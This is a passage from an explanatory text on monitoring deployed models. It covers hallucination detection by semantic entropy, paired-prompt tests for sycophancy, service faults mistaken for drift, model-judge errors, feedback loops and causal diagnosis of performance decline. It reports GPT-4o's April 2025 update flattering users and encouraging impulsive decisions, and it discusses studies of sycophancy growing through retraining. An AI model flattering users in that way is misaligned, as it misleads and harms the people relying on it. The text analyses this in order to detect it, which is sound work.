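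With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. This figure excludes ten endpoints with unusual set-ups, such as very low numerical precision. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous release of the same model when these came from the developer's own platform with default settings, and it detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. When another company served that release, the audit detected a 10% share 69% of the time, so detection depended heavily on how the provider ran the substitute.

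### Semantic entropy

A model that has not changed can still invent facts. Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. One way to look for hallucinations is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers conflict. Comparing the words directly would raise too many false alarms, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" give the same answer.

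Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, measures the spread of meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The program samples K answers and uses a second language model to decide which of them imply each other in both directions. Answers that do so go into the same group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

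semantic entropy = −Σ p_k · ln(p_k)

Suppose six of ten answers about a bridge give 1932 as its opening year, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The operator flags answers above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

A long answer may contain both true and false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time. It samples 25 answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

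*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes Farquhar and colleagues' approach as highly competitive with other detectors but compute-intensive, since it samples many answers to every question. The paper's own statistical estimator reached the same performance with 41% fewer sampled answers on average, which would reduce ten answers to about six.

The method cannot detect an error that appears in every sample. In a test with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. Their semantic entropy was zero, the lowest possible value, so any threshold that flagged them would also flag every consistent correct answer. The share of hallucinations the method misses is probably larger, because the 12% excludes false answers that had the same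 meaning in different words. These results contradict *HalluScan*, which treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is factually grounded.

Taking more samples helps only a little. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 10 samples will all agree in 60% of tests, and 20 samples in 36%. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain. This could expose guesses that the model happens to repeat, but not a falsehood that it learned firmly from its training data.

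### Paired prompts and sycophancy

The paired test for bias in loan decisions also works on prompts. It can reveal biases such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An engineer can ask each factual yes-or-no question twice, once as a user who believes the answer is yes and once as a user who believes it is no.

Suppose a model gives conflicting answers to 40 of 200 such questions. In 37 cases each answer agrees with the user who asked, and in the other three each answer contradicts the user. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 50 million tests, so the model is sycophantic. The engineer should also ask each question twice in identical words to find out how many conflicts come from random sampling alone.

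A model can be sycophantic even when no factual question is involved. It might side with whoever describes an argument, which the engineer could test by describing the same argument from each person's point of view. To test for flattery, the engineer could present the same essay once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which signals the company had before the release:

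| Signal | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Tests on stored prompts, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to the testers and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

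The trial was a poor check because it used a similar measure to the training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this probably amplified the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company also judges its trials by thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so a model that pleases users too much will do well in both training and trials. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of health had the same weakness, and its bias also became clear only on a separate measure.

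OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release because of a behavioural problem even when user trials look good.

### When a fault in the service looks like drift

Quality can also decline when the model itself has not changed, because of problems in the machines and software around it. Anthropic has published two accounts of such cases. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers its language model, Claude, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) mainly covers its coding agent, Claude Code.

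| Start | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Worse answers |
| 25 August 2025 | Engineers misconfigured some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Late August 2025 | A software change exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the likeliest token | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |
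| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to save time | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March 2026 | After an hour's break in a session, the software discarded earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Worse code, with a 3% drop in one test |

In both periods, the faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, irregular decline. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

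The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If misrouting had doubled the failure rate of those requests from 10% to 20%, the model's overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 percentage points. The share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, but the same doubling would still have added only 1.6 points. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

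An outside monitor would also have struggled to detect the fault. A customer who sent 15 short test requests a day, as in the method based on tied tokens, would at first have reached a wrong server on only about 11% of days, usually with just one request. The provider could have detected the fault much more easily by comparing results between groups of servers, because the fault depended on the server type. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

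In its Codex investigation, OpenAI ran the same tests on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines, which it removed. It also found a bug that made the agent switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI found no single large cause and concluded that several small faults had combined with changes in how people used the agent.

The Claude Code fault of 26 March made the software keep discarding earlier text, so the servers could no longer reuse stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Monitoring cost per session might have revealed the fault before anyone could show that the answers had become worse.

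### Finding a slice of text with few labels

Logs already include server types and start dates but usually not the subject or tone of a text, so someone has to read examples to decide which belong to a suspected slice. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, using online comments from a public dataset for detecting toxic language.

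The program starts with a few comments that a person has marked as inside or outside the slice. It trains a small classifier on the internal activity that each comment produces in Llama 3.1, an open language model. It then shows the person the comments the classifier is least certain about, adds the new labels and retrains the classifier.

The best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on the "disagree" slice with 250 slice labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8%. For several slices, the researchers put the share of labels needed at 2–10%. Asking for labels on comments the classifier was uncertain about worked better than asking for labels on random ones. Slices defined by a group, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments share obvious words. In one set-up, accuracy on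 some slices based on readers' reactions, including "disagree" and "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If a slice holds 20% of the comments, a classifier that never assigns anything to it is 80% accurate. The researchers also reported the highest test accuracy for each set-up, which makes the results look somewhat better than an operator could expect. People had defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to recognise a known slice from few labels, but not that it can discover an unknown one where the model often fails.

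### Errors of model judges

People cannot read millions of answers, so operators often have another language model grade them. The grading model is a classifier with its own errors, and its provider can change it, as with any hosted model.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are bad. The judge correctly flags 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so it reports a failure rate of

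0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%

After an unannounced update, the judge flags only 70% of the bad answers. The reported rate falls to 11.5%, so the assistant seems to have improved although its answers have not changed. Methods that use a model as one component have the same weakness. If the model that groups answers for semantic entropy starts to treat 1932 and 1934 as equivalent, the entropy falls and the method misses hallucinations.

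Whether a monitor catches a fault can depend on which model version it runs on. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic gave its automatic code reviewer the faulty code change of 26 March, with the relevant code available for context. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it on the older Opus 4.6. This is only one bug, but it had already passed several human and automated reviews.

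A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar data. If both have learned the same wrong date for a bridge, the judge will mark the wrong answer as right every time. The reported failure rate will be too low from the start, so the error won't show up as drift. A judge from another provider may share fewer of these errors, but as the tests of contradictory claims showed, two models can agree and both be wrong.

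An operator can check for both problems by having people grade a few hundred answers, then running the judge on the same set at regular intervals. If the judge's grades for those answers change, the judge has drifted. If its grades differ from the human ones mainly on one subject, it is biased on that subject. A fixed set gradually stops resembling live traffic, so people also need to grade a small random sample of new answers, including some that the judge has passed.

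## What happens to the signals when the model shapes its own data?

Suppose the controller at the stadium lets the 5G cell sleep on a match evening. The crowd wants to use 100 gigabytes of data in the next quarter-hour, but the 4G cells can carry only 60. The traffic log will show 60 gigabytes, because people who give up on a video generate no traffic. A controller retrained on that log will learn that the 4G cells have enough capacity for match evenings. Slow speeds on the 4G cells would expose the mistake, but only if the operator uses them as labels.

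This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions change the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. These errors can pass from one version of the model to the next, unlike a robot's errors, which compound within a single task. A drift monitor may not help either, because the new loads will match the reference window if it also comes from evenings when the cell was in sleep mode.

### How decisions get into the data

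Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What people are really like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
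| Feature | What the system measures about them | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |

The lender's problem is known as selective labels, which means that the right answer becomes available only after certain decisions. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. Of the 300 it rejects, 240 would have repaid. The lender sees an error rate of 5%, but the real rate is 275 in 1,000, or 27.5%. If the labels were only delayed, the lender would eventually discover the other 240 errors, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

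In an outcome loop, the label arrives, but the decision has already changed it. A sampling loop can make a failing product look better. If a voice assistant gets 5% of requests wrong for native speakers and 20% for everyone else, and native speakers make 80% of the requests, its overall error rate is 8%. If all the other users then leave, the rate falls to 5%, although the assistant has not improved for anyone.

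People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feedback loop. A loan applicant might open several credit lines to raise a credit score without becoming more able to repay. The same score then indicates a higher risk than before, so this is concept drift. If applicants instead become better at managing money, the change is closer to covariate shift. A monitor that tracks only the scores cannot distinguish the two.

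Feedback can also correct a bias. In one of the researchers' simulations, a recommender system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the system collected new data on what these users clicked, the bias almost disappeared.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In its simplest model, two districts have the same true crime rate, and one officer visits one of them each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of all recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, that district's count goes up by one.

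Here is one possible run, starting with a single recorded incident in each district. It leaves out the days when the officer found nothing, because they do not change the counts.

| Latest incident | Count in A | Count in B | Chance that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| In A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| In A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| In B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| In A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| In A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

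As the counts grow, each new incident changes the chance less. Once the counts reach 500 and 200, another incident moves it by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so the effect of early luck becomes almost permanent.

If districts A and B start with a and b recorded incidents, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If each starts with one incident, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If A starts with 300 and B with 100, A's share ends up between 70% and 80% about 98% of the time. A larger set of skewed records therefore makes the software more likely to stay wrong.

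The forecasts would look accurate throughout, because the district with 71% of the predicted crime would also have about 71% of the recorded crime. An engineer could find the error by dividing each district's incidents by its visits, which would give about the same rate in both districts.

If the true rates differ even slightly, at 10% and 11% per visit, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second district. Reports from residents weaken this effect because they do not depend on where the officer goes. According to the paper's formula, the district with the lower rate should get 48% of the visits. It gets 46% if reports and police discoveries have equal weight, but only 38% if reports have a tenth of the weight. These figures assume that residents of both districts report crime in proportion to its true rate, which may not be true in a real city. Ensign and colleagues also show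 that correcting the data before it reaches the software can stop the loop and let the software learn the true rates.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Retraining may seem the natural remedy for a model that changes its own data in this way, and the paper examines what happens when it is retrained repeatedly.

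Their simplest example is a biased coin, but the same mathematics can describe a lender. Suppose that 60% of riskier borrowers and 40% of safer ones would pay late if everyone paid the same interest. The lender charges more when the predicted risk is higher. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual late-payment rate moves 3 points in the same direction.

| Model | Predicted late payment, riskier borrowers | Actual late payment |
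|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Retrained once | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Retrained twice | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Stable point | 64.3% | 64.3% |

At the stable point, the model fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives the same model. The inputs have stopped changing and the predictions match the outcomes. But the lender's interest rates have widened the gap between riskier and safer borrowers from 20 points to almost 29.

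The stable model is also less accurate than one that predicts 75% for riskier borrowers and 25% for safer ones, with an average squared error of 0.230 compared with 0.225. The second model has a lower error because it pushes the real rates to 67.5% and 32.5%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. A lender who looked only for the lowest error would therefore choose a model that widens the gap between the two groups to 35 points.

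Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives ε < γ/β as the condition for reaching a single stable point. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises), and β measures how sensitive the slope of the loss is to changes in the model or the data. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature requirement, so the guarantee does not cover them.

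Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, stable models are close to the most accurate one. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, and repeated retraining leads to it.

### When a useful warning looks like a failing model

In medicine, people often predict an event so that they can prevent it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied this situation with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a warning by booking a follow-up appointment after five days.

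Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without follow-up. All 100 get an appointment, which prevents half of the returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, appears to be 20% instead of 40%. The model looks worse as the hospital prevents more returns. If an engineer retrained the model on these outcomes without recording the appointments, it would predict a 20% risk for such patients. Clinicians might then stop booking follow-ups, and the return rate would go back up to 40%.

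The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital, can be misleadingly high. Patients who receive no follow-up tend to be those at lowest risk, so their results overstate how well the model would do if no one received follow-up. This can hide a real decline in the model's performance for a long time.

Feng and colleagues' model predicts each patient's risk both with and without follow-up. They compared three standards for monitoring it:

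1. The average predictive values stay above set limits.
2. The predictive values stay above set limits in each chosen group of patients.
3. The predicted risks are not too extreme in any group, such as a prediction of 90% where the true risk is 70%.

They tested each standard on simulated data, first with clinicians choosing the treatment, then with treatment assigned partly at random. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. In the main simulations, the patients' true risk rose suddenly after the 500th patient.

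The naive monitor was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the observed positive predictive value. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, those using the third standard were consistently the most likely to detect the change, but their alarms may mean only that the predictions were too extreme from the start.

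Random treatment helped the monitor detect a rise in risk among patients with follow-up, but slowed detection when risk rose among patients without follow-up. Without randomisation, most patients received no follow-up, so the monitor had more data on that group. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to use the third standard with ordinary clinical data. This requires the records to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone.

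### Retraining on a model's own output

Models can also supply their own labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in hospitals that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds are nurses, a model that always picks the likelier answer will label every photograph "nurse". Adding 300 of these labels to a dataset of 200 nurses and 100 doctors raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83%. A model that instead picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time leaves the share about the same.

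Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can grow when each round of training adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model:

growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

Here δ is the most that training can add to the bias already in the data, and it is assumed not to increase as the dataset grows. The limit is 5δ if people label a fifth of the new examples and 2δ if they label half.

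The first test used images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% of the new labels coming from the model, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy improved because it had more data, so monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed this rise.

The second test used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, this rose to 97% within 16 rounds, and even when it supplied 50%, the rate reached 95%. The first model's δ of about 20 points was a warning sign before any feedback began. An engineer can check for this by comparing a model's outputs with its training labels before letting it label new data.

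In a test on text, how the model chose its words mattered most. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When the model searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit.

Recent results on language models conflict. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on short biographies, then repeatedly trained it on biographies it had partly written itself. Their main score, which measured how differently the model recognised men's and women's professions, rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the model's result on a general knowledge test hardly changed. After five rounds the score was 19.4.

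The researchers conclude that bias grows before other measures show serious damage. Results from the first round support this, but those from later rounds are less clear. By round five, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%, on a test where guessing gives about 25%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, had improved, but the researchers calculated it on each round's training data, much of which the model had written. When they instead generated the biographies from a few examples, the bias score peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5.

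*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that amplification was usually rare. The researchers gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained new copies of the original model on those models' outputs. When the training data were documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. In one test with chat answers, a trait grew when the researchers introduced it with 24 examples but faded when they used 26. Models in which a trait grew often became incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in emojis.

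The exception was preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and rewarded that model's own answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Proskurina and colleagues also found that bias grew more weakly and less regularly when they restarted each time. Restarting from an earlier model therefore seems a sensible precaution, although the evidence comes from fairly small models and simplified training.

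### Testing for feedback, and what it costs

An ordinary drift detector cannot show whether the model caused a change. To find out, the operator has to vary some predictions or decisions at random and see what happens next.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, do this by adding a small random number to each live prediction. The program records the number and checks whether it is related to the next prediction for the same case. Because the number is random, only feedback can create a real relationship. In the simplest version, the strength of the feedback is

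β = covariance(next prediction, added number) / variance(added number)

If adding 0.1 raises the next prediction by 0.03 on average, β is 0.3. The standard error of this estimate is about s/(σ√n), where s is the natural variation in the next prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the added numbers and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.016. Halving σ would require four times as many cases for the same precision.

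The researchers added artificial feedback to records from a search engine, and the method recovered the general shape of that feedback. The method suits systems in which small changes in a prediction have small effects. If the threshold at the mast is 0.2, adding 0.02 to an output of 0.03 would still leave the cell asleep. Small noise would therefore reveal feedback only in borderline decisions, and would miss it on an evening when the controller's output is wrong and far from the threshold.

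*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes larger changes to the predictions. A program divides the cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction regardless of the model's output, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases of one kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. The method worked well on artificial data, but its false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20% despite a significance level of 1%. It also requires giving some cases wrong predictions on purpose, which would be unacceptable for many medical decisions.

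A holdout group is a random share of cases in which the operator does not follow the model's decision. At the masts, the operator could keep a cell awake in 2% of the quarter-hours when the controller would switch it off. If 70 cells would otherwise sleep for half of each day, this would provide about 2,000 checks a month and give up about 2% of the energy savings. Switching off cells that the controller would keep on could reveal missed chances to save energy, but might slow customers' phones. To create a holdout group, a lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, and a hospital might have to withhold follow-up from patients it believes are at risk.

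To use these cases properly, the operator should log the probability of each decision at the time. Suppose the controller recommends sleep in 1,000 quarter-hours, and the cell stays awake in a random 20 of them. The probability of staying awake is 0.02, so each of the 20 has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. If the cell turns out to be needed in four, the estimate is 4 × 50, or 200 wrong recommendations out of 1,000. With so few checks, the true error rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

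The weighting fails if one of the decisions can never occur. For example, a controller that always switches a cell off below a fixed threshold provides no cases below that threshold in which the cell stayed on. When people make the final decision, the operator has to estimate the probabilities from past behaviour. Feng and colleagues note that accurate models make this harder, because clinicians who trust a model rarely go against its advice.

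### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires developers to design these systems to eliminate the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or to reduce it as far as they can. Developers must also take suitable measures against any such loops, but the article does not specify which. Its wording does not clearly cover a fixed model whose predictions change people's outcomes, as the hospital model's could.

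These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

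## How do the signals together point to a cause?

Drift, errors and conflicting predictions each have several possible causes, including the model's own earlier decisions. Looking at all three together rules out some of these causes. The table gives the most likely reading of common combinations, with a check that could confirm or refute it.

| What the monitors show | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
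| Inputs drift, error rate steady | Harmless change | Label a sample of the least familiar inputs and count the errors |
| Errors rise, inputs steady | Concept drift or faulty labels | Have a second person label the same cases without seeing the first labels |
| Errors concentrated in one slice since launch | Gap in the training data | Count the slice's training examples, add more, and retest on cases kept aside |
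| One feature jumps suddenly | Broken data feed | Compare the feature with the raw records behind it |
| Conflicts rise, inputs steady | Changed model or software | Run stored inputs through the earlier version |
| Nothing unusual | Healthy model or consistent bias | Run a paired test, or compare predictions with an outcome the model was not trained to predict |

Some experimental evidence supports reading the signals this way. In the tests reported in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), different types of drift had different effects on the inputs, the relation between inputs and answers, and the model's performance.

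When errors rise without drift, the labels are as suspect as the model. At the mast, a faulty update to the simulation that supplies the right answers could suddenly raise the measured error rate, even if the controller's decisions were as good as before. If a second labeller mostly agrees with the model, the original labels are probably wrong, but if the second labeller confirms those labels, concept drift is more likely. The engineer can then check for concept drift by comparing the right answers for old and new cases with nearly identical inputs.

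A sudden jump in one feature can also reflect a real change. The first match at the stadium would make the load jump, and the base station's raw counters would jump too. If the counters stayed flat, the fault would be somewhere between them and the model.

The last row is the hardest to check because a consistent bias can persist without triggering any monitor. This could have happened with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of health.

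### Dividing a rise in errors between inputs and answers

Several causes can act at once. The stadium brings heavy loads that were rare in the controller's training data, and it also changes the correct output for quiet Saturday afternoons. An engineer with labels from before and after the change can estimate how much each cause contributed.

Suppose the controller is wrong in 5% of ordinary quarter-hours and 30% of those on busy evenings. Ordinary quarter-hours used to make up 80% of the total and now make up half. If nothing else has changed, the error rate should rise as follows:

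before: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

after: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

If the new labels show an error rate of 20%, the changed mix accounts for 7.5 of the 10 extra percentage points. The other 2.5 come from higher error rates within the slices, which suggests that the right answers for the same loads have changed.

The same split works for any set of inputs. If e_ref(x) and e_new(x) are the probabilities of an error on input x before and after, then

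change in error rate = Σ (P_new(x) − P_ref(x)) · e_ref(x) + Σ P_new(x) · (e_new(x) − e_ref(x))

The first sum is the effect of the changed inputs, and the second is the effect of the changed answers.

With only two slices, the 2.5 points could have another explanation. If busy evenings now include more sudden surges, the error rate within that slice could rise even though the right answer for every pattern of load is unchanged. Narrower slices would help separate the two explanations, but each would contain fewer labelled cases. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) has a similar weakness. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a credit model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever is left to a worse model or concept drift. But the remainder also includes any change the earlier steps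 measured badly.

The remaining 2.5 points may also be due to chance. With 200 new labelled cases and a true error rate of 17.5%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a measured rate of 20% would not be unusual. The engineer would need about 1,000 cases for a gap of that size to be fairly convincing, and more if the old error rates were uncertain.

### Comparing the cases that both periods share

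Most models have too many inputs for cases to be divided into a few slices. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead uses a classifier that estimates how likely each case is to be new rather than old. Overall, the most weight goes to the kinds of cases that the classifier finds hard to place, because they occur in both periods. With equal numbers of old and new cases, an old case that looks 90% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.9, and a new case with the same inputs gets 0.1. Both weighted samples then have approximately the same mix of inputs, which the paper calls the shared distribution.

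The method divides the fall in performance into three parts:

1. **From the old inputs to the shared ones, with the old answers.** This part is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common.
2. **From the old answers to the new ones, on the shared inputs.** This part measures the change in the relation between inputs and answers.
3. **From the shared inputs to the new ones, with the new answers.** This part is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

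Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each problem themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis.

| Problem | Main part of the fall | Remedy | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from West Virginia, without data on education, used in Maryland | Changed answers | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
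| Training data only from people aged 25 or under | Rare or unseen cases | Train on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under in the training data | Changed inputs, with more of the fall from familiar cases | Give older people more weight | 69% to 80% |

The Maryland case shows why "changed answers" can occur without people behaving differently. Marylanders tend to have more education, which affects employment. Because the model didn't include education, two people with the same inputs, one in each state, had different chances of having a job. In the stadium case, the missing input is the fixture list.

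The result also depends on how the model represents its inputs. The researchers examined a satellite-image classifier trained to give old and new images similar internal features. This reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from changed answers, because making the features similar weakened their connection with the right answers. The classifier did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

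All of this requires labels from both periods, although the operator may need far fewer new labels than training another model would require. As with reweighting, the old and new inputs must also overlap. Otherwise the operator has no way to tell whether the right answers for the new inputs have changed.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of changed answers is undefined where the old and new inputs don't overlap. Their alternative uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. It pairs old inputs mostly with nearby new ones and compares their answers. The result is defined and engineers can estimate it from data, but it means something slightly different, because when the inputs in a pair are far apart, their answers may differ even though the rule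 connecting inputs and answers has stayed the same.

### What a causal diagram adds

The division into inputs and answers is often too coarse. A hospital may want to know whether a model got worse because patients are older, because doctors order different tests, or because the same illness now has a different outcome. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for separating such causes. The engineer supplies a causal diagram showing which variables directly influence others. The method treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as one mechanism and estimates how much each changed mechanism contributed to the fall in performance.

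The diagram matters because the same fall in performance can have different causes. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts Y from X, and its error rises by the same amount whether the average of Y shifts and X follows, or the average of X shifts and Y follows. The rise is due to the change in Y if Y causes X, and to the change in X if X causes Y. In general, observations alone cannot show which variable causes the other, so the engineer needs outside knowledge.

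The order of the calculation can also affect the result. Suppose all the extra errors in the mast example occur on busy evenings, where the error rate rises from 30% to 35%. If the engineer changes the mix of quarter-hours first, the changed answers account for 2.5 points. If the engineer changes the answers first, they account for only 1 point (0.2 × 5), because busy evenings are still rare. Zhang and colleagues average over every possible order, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. This assigns 1.75 points to the changed answers and 8.25 to the changed mix, which still add up to 10.

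An exact calculation with ten mechanisms needs the model's performance under 1,024 combinations of old and new mechanisms. The program estimates these performance figures by reweighting labelled cases, so this method also fails without overlap. The method assumes that the diagram is right and that the data include every variable in it. If the diagram is wrong, the program may attribute part of the change in performance to mechanisms that have not changed.

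The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had therefore found a real cause, though the share it attributed to age did not exactly predict the effect of the repair.

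*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for causes within slices without a full causal diagram. The engineer first chooses the smallest slice and the smallest decline that matter. The program then uses half of the data to find a slice that seems to have got worse, and the other half to test whether the decline is real. If it is, the program checks which variables could explain it and keeps those that the data cannot rule out, so a small dataset tends to leave more possible causes. Even with 8,000 simulated cases from each period, the program detected changed answers in a small slice in only 56% of trials, compared with 94% for changed inputs, so a slice may have got worse even when the program finds nothing.

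### Telling a broken feed from a changed world

In one of their real tests, Singh and colleagues moved a model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The model predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its overall accuracy fell by 6.1%, but by 15.4% in a slice with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits was the most likely source of both changed inputs and changed answers. When one variable is the likely source of both, its definition may have changed, so the researchers compared how the two hospitals extracted it and found a difference. After they corrected the difference, changed inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any slice.

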